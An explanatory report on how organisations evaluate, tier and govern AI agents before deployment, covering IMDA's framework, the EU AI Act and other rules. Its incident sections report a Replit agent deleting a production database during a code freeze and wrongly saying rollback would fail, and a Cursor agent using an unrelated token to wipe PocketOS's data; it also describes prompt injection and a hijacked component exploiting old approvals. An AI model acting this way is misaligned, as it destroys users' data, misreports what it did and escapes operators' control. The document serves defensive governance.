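# Evaluating and governing AI agents before organisations deploy them

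## What AI agents are and why organisations struggle to approve them

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal that a person has set. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, while an agent can read a customer's complaint, find the order, issue a refund and write to the customer. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and do routine office work. The organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer, whether it built or bought the agent. Before the agent handles real records or money, someone at the deployer has to decide whether it is fit for the job.

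A hypothetical retailer receives 50,000 refund requests a month and wants an agent to handle them. With ordinary software, the retailer could read the programmers' rules and check that the program follows them. But an agent may take different steps on two identical requests, and its parts usually come from several companies.

### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, divides an agent into components. The central component is the language model, which interprets the request and produces the next step. Instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits, such as refunding only items returned within 30 days. Memory holds information from earlier in the conversation or from previous conversations. In planning, the model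 outputs a series of steps, such as finding the order, checking the date, calculating the refund and paying it.

Tools connect the model to other systems. To pay a refund, for example, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to use an outside function, and conventional software carries out the request. The retailer's agent would need one tool to read the order database, another to pay refunds and a third to send email. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model with instructions, memory and tools.

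The remaining parts, controls and logs, are there for safety. Controls include access limits, human approvals and guardrails (checks that can block an unsafe instruction or action). Logs record what the agent did, and the full record of one run, including tool calls, is called a trajectory. Two companies can use the same model and still have very different agents, for example if only one gives its agent a payment tool.

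IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the set of actions it can take, from its autonomy, how far it decides what to do without a person's approval. People often conflate the two when they call an agent "powerful".

| | What sets it | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-space | Tools and permissions | The refund agent can read orders and the returns policy, and nothing else | It can also pay refunds, change orders and email customers |
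| Autonomy | Instructions and human approval | It follows a fixed procedure, and a clerk approves every refund | It works out its own way to settle a complaint, and staff check some of the logs afterwards |

A deployer can set an agent's autonomy and its action-space separately. One of IMDA's examples is a software agent that can search and read any file without asking but cannot change any of them, so it has a good deal of autonomy in a small action-space. Computer-use agents have a much larger action-space. They operate a browser and a desktop as a person would, so they can do roughly whatever a person at that computer could, which is hard even to list.

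Giving an agent little autonomy is safer but takes a lot of staff time. If a clerk at the retailer spent two minutes on each of the 50,000 requests, approvals would take about 1,670 hours a month, or about ten people's working time. Clerks who approve hundreds of correct refunds a day may also stop looking closely, which IMDA discusses as automation bias and alert fatigue.

### How an error becomes an action

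Suppose a customer buys three items for £120 and returns one that cost £20, but the model mistakes the order total for the price of the returned item. A chatbot would display the wrong amount, which a clerk could correct, whereas an agent would send it to the payment system in a tool call. The payment system would check that the call had a valid credential and then refund £120.

The mistake spreads to other systems once the agent enters a full refund on the order. The stock system reads that entry and adds three items to the warehouse count, although the customer still has two of them, and the website sells those two to somebody else. A month later the customer reports that one of the items they kept is faulty, and the agent rejects the claim because the order shows a full refund. Every step after the first is correct given the record, so a reviewer who checks any later step alone will find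 nothing wrong. IMDA describes the same pattern in a supply chain, where one invented stock figure leads to orders for far too much or too little.

IMDA sorts the harm that agents can do into five types. The first is erroneous actions, such as the £120 payment. The second is unauthorised actions, such as paying a large refund without the approval that company policy requires. The third is biased or unfair actions, which could include granting refunds more readily to customers who write fluent English. The fourth is data breaches. An agent could email one customer's address to another, or a breach could result from prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent in material it reads. The fifth is disruption to connected systems, such as flooding a payment provider with requests or deleting a database. Using several agents together creates further ways to fail. IMDA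 gives the hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks them.

### How long agents can work

The length of task that agents can complete has grown quickly. The evaluation group METR measures it with a "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, commonly 50%. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

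The trend is more certain than the exact time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. If the same held for the 27-hour figure, the true value could be between about 12 and 62 hours.

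Either end of that range is far more than the retailer needs, since a person can settle a refund in minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how often an agent fails on short, routine work or how bad those failures are. At a 99% success rate, the retailer's agent would still get 500 requests wrong every month. A long horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a particular organisation's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

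Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the gap between accuracy and reliability. They scored 15 models on whether they behave the same way on repeated runs, cope with small changes in wording or data formats, signal when they are likely to be wrong, and keep the damage small when they fail. Over two years of model releases, accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. An average success rate hides this difference because it counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted file as one failure each.

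### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. The agent could also run commands on his project. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and the project was under a "code and action freeze". The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Its output then stated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded.

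Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central one, that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Replit afterwards added the missing check, a technical barrier between the copy of the system where developers try things out and the one real users depend on. Masad also said the company was building a mode in which the agent could plan but not change the code, so the freeze seems to have depended on the agent following instructions.

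The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, the environment for trying out changes before release, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It then found an access token in a file unrelated to the job and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, the request wiped the production database and, as far as Crane could tell, its backups. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

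Nobody had asked for a deletion. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes this and lists narrower tokens that already existed, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Either way, a token created to manage web domains could destroy a company's main database. Railway also delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person made them through its dashboard, but ran them at once when a program sent the same request. It has since recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the delay to requests from programs.

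When their users asked what had happened, both agents produced apologetic text admitting that they had broken their rules. That text is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model will write a plausible explanation on request, whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. The commands and the permissions behind them are better evidence, and in both cases the agent's access allowed much more than its instructions did. One rule quoted in the PocketOS "confession" also does not quite fit what happened, since it forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". IMDA likewise advises deployers to enforce human approval through the system itself where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction.

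### What an approval can rest on

Evaluation means gathering evidence about how an agent behaves and how badly it can fail. Pre-deployment evaluation does this before real use, often in a sandbox, a test environment where the agent's actions cannot affect real systems. Governance is the set of decisions and rules about who may approve the agent, what it may do, who watches it and can stop it, and how the organisation enforces those rules. Assurance is a judgement that an agent, or the way an organisation manages it, meets a stated standard. It is independent when it comes from a body that neither built nor deploys the agent.

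At the retailer, running a thousand trial refunds would be evaluation. A rule that only the finance director can raise the agent's payment limit would be governance. If an outside auditor examined the trials and concluded that they supported the retailer's claims, that would be assurance. Doing one well does not make up for a gap in another. A well-tested agent can still do great harm if an engineer later gives it a broader credential without needing approval.

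Evaluation also covers only what the testers thought to include. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, by Crane's account, "We have evals for this." The tests Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own assistant, which holds destructive operations for a person to review. Another company's agent made the deletion, through an older route into the system.

Calling an agent "trustworthy" is therefore useful only if the claim is narrow. No test shows that an agent is trustworthy in general, but a deployer can have evidence for a limited claim about a particular agent in a particular use. The retailer might claim that, with this version of the model, these instructions and a payment limit of £50, its agent paid the wrong sum in 2 of 1,000 trial refunds drawn from past requests. The claim does not cover business customers if the trials included none, and it no longer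 applies once someone replaces the model.

### Who controls the agent

Even a claim that narrow is hard for one organisation to establish alone. The model's developer chooses how to train it and when to release a new version. The platform company writes the scaffold, often including instructions that the deployer never sees. The deployer supplies the data, the credentials and its own instructions, and decides whose approval the agent needs. Each can change its part without knowing how the change will affect the others.

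In the PocketOS incident, four companies each controlled part of the system. Anthropic could test its model but could not see the files on a customer's machine. Cursor controlled the scaffold but had no reason to know what a stray token could do. Railway received a request with a valid credential and treated it like one from any automated script. PocketOS had put the token in its files, but its founder, Crane, did not know how much the token gave access to. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and Railway partly blamed the token's broad permissions. Which company would be legally liable for the loss is a separate question.

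The retailer would be in a similar position. It could ask the developer how the model performed in tests, but those tests would not have used the retailer's payment tool or returns policy. It could also ask the platform company about guardrails, but would learn little about how they work on its own customers' messages. IMDA counts an outside supplier as a risk factor in itself, because the deployer may have limited visibility into the agent and limited control over it. Only the deployer has the complete agent, with the real tools and permissions, so it has to test the combination, including the parts it cannot see into.

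## Who answers for an agent and what the law requires

The retailer decides whether to approve the refund agent, but several people and teams are involved. The head of customer service wants shorter queues, the engineers know how the agent behaves in trials, and the security team knows what the agent's credentials let it access. Unless they agree beforehand who decides what, each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked.

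### Dividing the decision inside the deployer

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility for an agent among four groups. Leaders, such as board members and executives, define which uses the organisation permits, what data agents may reach and how staff escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and attack the agent to find its weaknesses. Users follow the usage policy and report faults.

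That scheme has no separate role for the manager whose work the agent does, or for a risk or compliance team. Both appear in an IMDA case study of a three-agent system that drafts sections of internal reports at PwC Singapore, a professional-services firm. A "use case owner" is accountable for the system's responsible use and confirms that it suits its purpose. A technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls. The developers build and monitor the system, and subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

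Combining the two gives the retailer a workable division of labour.

| Role | Decision that belongs to it | For the hypothetical refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Whether the job needs an agent, and what errors the business can tolerate | The head of customer service decides which kinds of refund to hand over |
| Engineering | How to build and test the agent, and what the results support | The lead engineer states how often it paid the wrong sum in trials |
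| Security | Which credentials the agent holds, and its minimum protections | The security team issues a payment credential that works only up to £50 |
| Risk or compliance | Whether the evidence satisfies the law and company policy | The compliance officer can refuse release until the trials include business customers |
| Board or executives | Which uses the company permits and how much risk it accepts | The board settles any dispute between the business owner and compliance |

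The compliance officer can refuse a launch, whereas PwC's risk team only advises. Advice may be enough for a drafting tool, because a specialist reads every page before anyone uses it. The refund agent would pay customers before anyone checked its work, so the business owner, who gains most from an early launch, should not make the final decision on launching it.

PwC's developers also watch for changes to the underlying model and manage updates themselves, so that end users don't have to. This job is easy to leave unassigned because it starts after the launch meeting. A small company won't have five departments, so one person may fill several rows of the table. As PocketOS learned, someone still has to be responsible for finding out what each credential gives access to.

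### What a contract can shift

IMDA's map of the supply chain outside the organisation includes model developers, platform providers, companies that build finished agents, and companies whose tools those agents call. One company can fill several of these roles. IMDA advises deployers to check how their contracts divide duties, especially on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the contracts leave larger gaps than they can accept.

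It also recommends asking for technical features such as access keys with a limited scope, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the supplier can't provide them, the deployer can look for another product, build its own, or give the agent a smaller job that doesn't involve sensitive data. The retailer might add a clause requiring the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so that the retailer can repeat its trials.

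Terms like these help to settle which company bears a loss, but they don't normally give the customer somebody else to complain to. Air Canada learned this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website answered that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline, which admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

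Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason a customer should check one part of the site against another. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

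A small-claims decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and this one concerned wrong information, whereas an agent might also take actions such as cancelling a ticket. The legal ground is still useful to a deployer because Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which required the tribunal to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline gave no information about the nature of the chatbot. A company with dated test results and a record of the faults it had fixed could have argued that it took reasonable care, though it might still have lost.

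### When an agent counts as high-risk in the EU

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties before any harm occurs, whereas the liability in Moffatt's case arose afterwards. The Act distinguishes deployers from providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use under their own name. The law firm Cooley explains that it also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' outputs in the EU, so a British retailer with customers in Ireland would have to take it into account. Most of the demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems.

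An agent can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It qualifies if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. It also qualifies if it is put to one of the particular uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas they cover as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy.

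Paying refunds is probably not one of them. If the retailer used the same software to rank job applicants, however, that use would fall under employment, and using it to decide which shoppers could buy on credit might also qualify.

Whether a system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what the provider intends it for, judging by its instructions, contracts and sales material. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the tool's intended purpose includes those uses. For example, banning recruitment uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertisements showed the tool sorting CVs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

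Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the classification either. Suppose one agent reads CVs, another scores them and a third writes the rejection letters. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the three count as one system under the draft guidelines if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Having a recruiter approve every rejection doesn't change the classification, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and that oversight doesn't alter what the system is for.

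### When a deployer takes on a supplier's duties

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot determines its specific use, and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. This reading places more responsibility on the buyer than the draft guidelines do, at least where the supplier has marketed its tool for every use. Both readings involve Article 25 of the Act, under which a deployer can acquire a provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer would be changing the purpose if it bought a customer-service agent and used it to rank applicants.

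It would then have to show that the system met the Act's requirements, but the supplier would hold much of the evidence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the original provider to make technical documentation available, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, or risk a fine.

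A supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Well-advised suppliers will want that exclusion in their contracts, so the exception could deprive the rule of much of its effect. A retailer that overlooked the exclusion and put the agent to a high-risk use would take on all of a provider's obligations, with no right under Article 25 to the information it needed to meet them. The buyer's compliance team should read the supplier's exclusions before anyone uses the agent for a new purpose.

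### What high-risk deployers must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text on its AI Act site, sets out the main duties of a deployer that does not become a provider. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them.

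Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

Article 26 does not impose a general duty on deployers to test a system before using it. The Act requires the provider to assess the system before release, and a separate article requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. A private company that buys a high-risk agent could therefore comply with the wording of Article 26 without running a trial on its own data and tools.

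These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of product safety, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

If a company puts a high-risk agent into service before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment does not settle whether replacing the language model is a significant change. This matters a great deal for agents because suppliers replace models often.

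Two milder duties already apply outside the high-risk class. Every deployer must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate its systems, though the amended text does not require deployers to guarantee a particular level of literacy. Since 2 August 2026, new systems have had to disclose to people that they are dealing with a chatbot, as Cooley notes. This disclosure duty applies to the refund agent's first message to an EU customer, even if the law does not regulate its refunds.

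### The United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law for ordinary deployers. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top AI models for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The framework is aimed at the developers of those models, so a retailer that builds a refund agent on one of them has nothing to submit for examination.

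The retailer could still be affected. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare regards the result as licensing in practice. A deployer whose agent depended on a withdrawn model would have had to switch models and run new tests at short notice.

State law can apply directly to deployers. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered companies that use AI in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It required them to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and notify the people affected. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026 while arguments over the content continued, so a company should check the current text before planning around it. Like the EU's list, the 2024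 version selected systems by the kind of decision they make, and it would not have covered decisions about ordinary refunds.

### Singapore's advice and Australia's "must"

Singapore's IMDA has a governance framework specifically for AI agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The government launched the framework in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

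IMDA illustrates the framework's four dimensions with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people operate through chat apps and that was released with few security controls.

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** Organisations should keep OpenClaw, in its standard form, away from critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. That would rule it out for the retailer's refunds.
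- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The organisation should match the agent's autonomy to the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the task.
- **Implement technical controls and processes.** Staff should give the agent its own credentials, attempt forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold, and log what the agent does afterwards.
- **Enable end-user responsibility.** Employees need training in what the agent can do and how careless use goes wrong.

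A company can't be fined for ignoring the framework. The framework could still matter in a dispute like Moffatt's, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might consider the official guidance available at the time.

The Australian Government uses much firmer language in an addendum to its technical standard for AI, which lists things that agencies "must" do. These include testing agents against unexpected inputs and evaluating whether an agent picks the right tool and passes it the right values, how it interacts with its surroundings, and how well it stores and retrieves information. The addendum is for government agencies, however, and puts no duty on a private retailer.

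The Australian addendum requires agencies to measure how often each agent completes its task, but it sets no minimum rate and no number of trials. Two agencies could both comply, one with ten test cases and the other with ten thousand. The requirement gives an official a reason to ask for test results, which is useful, but the agency still has to decide what results are good enough.

### Banks and the validation of models

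Bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate the models they use for lending and trading. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the influential *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It called for people independent of a model's development and use to examine its reasoning, monitor it and compare its outputs with what happened.

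The 2011 guidance is difficult to apply to agents because it described a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score fits that definition easily. But an agent that reads a customer's complaint, consults the score and freezes the account produces an action, and it is doubtful that the definition covers the whole process. A bank could validate the score thoroughly and still not know how often the agent freezes the wrong account.

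According to Conventus Law, Singapore's guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions explicitly include agentic AI, but they were still a proposal in January 2026. In the EU, a bank that deploys a high-risk system satisfies Article 26's monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules it already has under financial law, and it keeps the logs with its other financial records. Article 26's other duties still apply. A bank still cannot assume that a validation rule written for scoring models covers an agent, so it should ask its supervisor and test the whole agent in the meantime.

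### Should testing before deployment be compulsory?

Singapore's case for voluntary guidance is partly that it leaves companies room to experiment. The ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes an approach that puts guardrails in place "while providing space for innovation". Voluntary guidance is also faster to revise. IMDA revised its framework within four months, whereas the EU took about eight months, from proposal to publication, for an amendment that mainly postponed duties it had already enacted.

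The EU's delay also suggests a harder problem, that a compulsory test needs agreed content. Companies would have had to prove compliance in August 2026 without finished standards. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They had an obvious interest in delay, but they were right that the standards were missing. Requiring companies to test agents without a standard is likely to produce many documents but little knowledge about the agents.

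One argument for legal requirements is that voluntary guidance does least for the companies that most need it. A retailer that spends three months on trials may lose ground to a competitor that launches at once. The threat of a later lawsuit does little to correct this when each loss is small. Moffatt waited about 15 months after the flights for 650.88 dollars, and most people would have given up. The people harmed don't always have a say in the deployment either, and the drivers whose PocketOS bookings disappeared had none. Law can also compel suppliers to share what they know about their systems, whereas guidance can only tell buyers to ask.

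On balance, a narrow binding duty looks justified. Deployers of agents whose mistakes are costly or hard to reverse would have to test the complete agent before use and keep the results. Regulators would set out the test methods in guidance, which they could revise every few months. The duty would not depend on a finished technical standard, and it would give customers, courts and insurers a record to examine afterwards. Careful companies would spend little extra, since they need the tests anyway.

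The difficult part would be deciding which agents it covers. Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies systems by purpose, which works for recruitment or credit, where the decision itself can ruin someone's prospects. The PocketOS agent was doing routine programming work, which probably wouldn't be on any high-risk list, but it was dangerous because of the credentials it had.

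## Setting an agent's risk tier and permissions

A risk tier determines how much testing and human approval an agent, or one of its actions, needs. Legal categories can miss a dangerous agent, so a deployer needs its own assessment, starting with what the agent can do. The deployer scores the risk, checks that the job needs an agent, sorts the agent's actions into tiers, and turns the tiers into permissions that software enforces.

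The hypothetical retailer receives 50,000 refund requests a month. All its figures are illustrative, and amounts from here on are in US dollars. About 45,000 of the requests end in a refund of $200 or less, averaging $40, and the agent would pay those without approval. The other 5,000 are larger refunds or likely refusals, which go to a clerk. Customers log in, describe the problem in their own words and attach photographs. The agent looks up the order and the returns policy, pays through the retailer's payment provider and emails the customer. An outside supplier provides the model and the platform.

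### Scoring impact and likelihood

IMDA assesses risk by impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). It lists factors for each but sets no scale, so the retailer uses low, medium and high.

| Factor | What raises the risk | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact:* tolerance of error | Work that needs high accuracy, or on which other processes depend | Medium: the average refund is small, but the stock and accounts systems rely on the agent's entries |
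| Sensitive data | Personal or confidential data, especially if the agent's memory keeps it between sessions | High: the agent reads names, addresses and purchases |
| Read or write access | Power to change records, or a wide range of actions | High: it pays out money and updates orders |
| Reversibility | Changes that are hard to undo or that create obligations | Medium: staff can correct an order, but may not recover a payment |
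| *Likelihood:* autonomy | Freedom to choose the steps | Medium: it decides what to look up and what to ask |
| Task complexity | More steps, and more analysis at each | Medium: late returns are simple, but claims about damage are not |
| Outside content | Material from people the deployer doesn't control | High: every request comes from a member of the public |
| Supplier opacity | Little view of the agent, or control over it | High: the supplier runs the platform and can change the model |
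| Interacting agents | Several agents that pass work to each other | Low: there is only one |

Looking at how the high-scoring factors combine is more useful than averaging the scores, which would wrongly let the low score for interacting agents offset the high one for outside content. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through the system to see where it can go. At the retailer, a stranger's message goes into the model, and the model's output goes to the payment and email tools. Both tools therefore need limits that hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

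Reversibility is easy to overrate, so its score should cover everyone an agent's action can affect. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. An assessor who looked only at the user's own booking would have called the task reversible, because the user could cancel the class.

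### Does the job need an agent?

Some jobs are better suited to a fixed workflow, in which programmers write every step in advance. The test in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, is whether people can define success without specifying every step. If they can state the goal and the constraints but not the steps, an agent may be appropriate. A procedure with known steps is ordinary automation, even if it is long and looks complicated.

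The refund job contains both kinds of work. Nobody can script how to interpret a rambling complaint or what to ask about a blurred photograph. But working out the refund amount is simple arithmetic, so the retailer leaves it to code. The agent gives the payment tool an order number and an item, and the tool looks up the price. Because the agent never supplies an amount, it can't make the mistake in the earlier £120 example of confusing the order total with the price of one item, but it can still choose the wrong item.

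The retailer should also work out what it would cost to handle requests without an agent. If customers picked the item and the reason from a form, a fixed workflow might settle most requests and leave the disputes to clerks. The case for an agent depends on how many requests wouldn't fit the form, which the retailer can estimate from past messages.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells business automation, replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent built on its product, Hero. The changeover took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year, according to the case study in IMDA's framework. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

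About 60% of tickets fell into Tier 1, which covers low-severity work that staff can fully reverse, such as password resets, access requests and status questions. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a solution, the user confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. The system records the agent's stated reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer audits a cross-section "biweekly", presumably every two weeks.

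Another 30% went into Tier 2, which covers cases of moderate severity that are partly reversible, such as updates to the chart of accounts and failed connections between systems. The agent checks logs, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix in writing, but an engineer must approve the fix before it runs. The last 10% went into Tier 3, which covers production deployments and changes to security or permissions. The agent does not handle these, though Dayos says it will reconsider some as safeguards improve.

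The method is easy to copy, but the case study is weak evidence that it works. IMDA invites organisations to submit their own experiences, and Dayos submitted this one about a product it sells. The case study gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how many Tier 1 tickets went wrong or how many of those the audits caught.

Some of the boundaries between tiers are also doubtful. "Access requests" are in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" are in Tier 3, yet granting someone access usually modifies a permission. An engineer can reverse a password reset, but can't undo what an impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm gives no protection in either case, because the user is the one who wants the access.

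### Tiers for the refund agent's actions

A deployer can assign tiers to whole agents or to single actions. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts whole agents into five levels of agency, with a quick process for the lowest and an architecture review for the higher ones. Sorting whole agents helps a deployer decide how much scrutiny each one needs before launch. For permissions, the retailer follows Dayos and assigns tiers to single actions, since looking up an order and paying out $500 need different rules.

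| Action | Tier | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders and the returns policy | 1: agent acts alone, staff audit a sample | Read only, and only the orders of the customer who is logged in |
| Pay a refund of $200 or less | 1 | Price taken from the order; money returns to the original payment method; one refund per item |
| Email the customer | 1 | Only to the address on the account |
| Pay more than $200 | 2: agent prepares, clerk approves | The payment system holds the refund until a clerk releases it |
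| Refuse a refund | 2 | The agent drafts the refusal and a clerk sends it |
| Change customers' account details | 3: barred | The agent has no tool for it |
| Change its own limits | 3 | Only the security team can edit them |

At two minutes a case, Tier 2 would take about 170 hours of clerks' time a month, or roughly one person's job. If clerks approved everything, the work would take ten people.

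### Turning tiers into limits

The agent first needs its own identity. If it logged in with a clerk's account, the records would not show whether the agent or the clerk had paid a refund, and the agent would have all the clerk's permissions. IMDA advises giving each agent a unique identity, linking it to a person or department responsible for the agent, and keeping all the identities in one central register. The register lets the security team find and remove agents that nobody uses any more.

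The permissions attached to that identity should follow least privilege, which means granting only the access the task requires. IMDA adds that, as a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The retailer applies the same idea to its customers. Its order tool takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any name in the message, so a customer who writes "I am also asking for my neighbour" can't reach the neighbour's orders. This prevents what security specialists call a "confused deputy" failure, where someone with few rights gets a system with many rights to act for them.

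When an organisation checks an agent's permissions also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component and approves broad access once, at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the old approval, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission at every request would stop the attacker from exploiting the old approval, and separating the agents would make it harder to reach the others.

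A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. The refund agent would make about 1,500 small refunds a day, totalling $60,000. If a fault or an attack raised every refund to $200, the retailer would pay out $300,000 in a day without breaking the $200 rule. A daily cap of $75,000 would limit that loss, but on the busiest days after Christmas it would delay honest refunds until a manager raised it. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, reports using a similar cap for its payroll agent, set before each monthly run at total base salary plus a margin. The World Economic Forum also suggests capping what an agent costs to run, because model use can become expensive if the agent gets stuck in a loop.

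Software should enforce all these limits, since an agent might not follow written instructions. IMDA considers model-based checks useful for risks that are hard to define in a rule, such as harmful language. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for agent risks, lists vague instructions and tools without role-based access controls as separate risks, so clearer instructions don't fix a tool that accepts any request.

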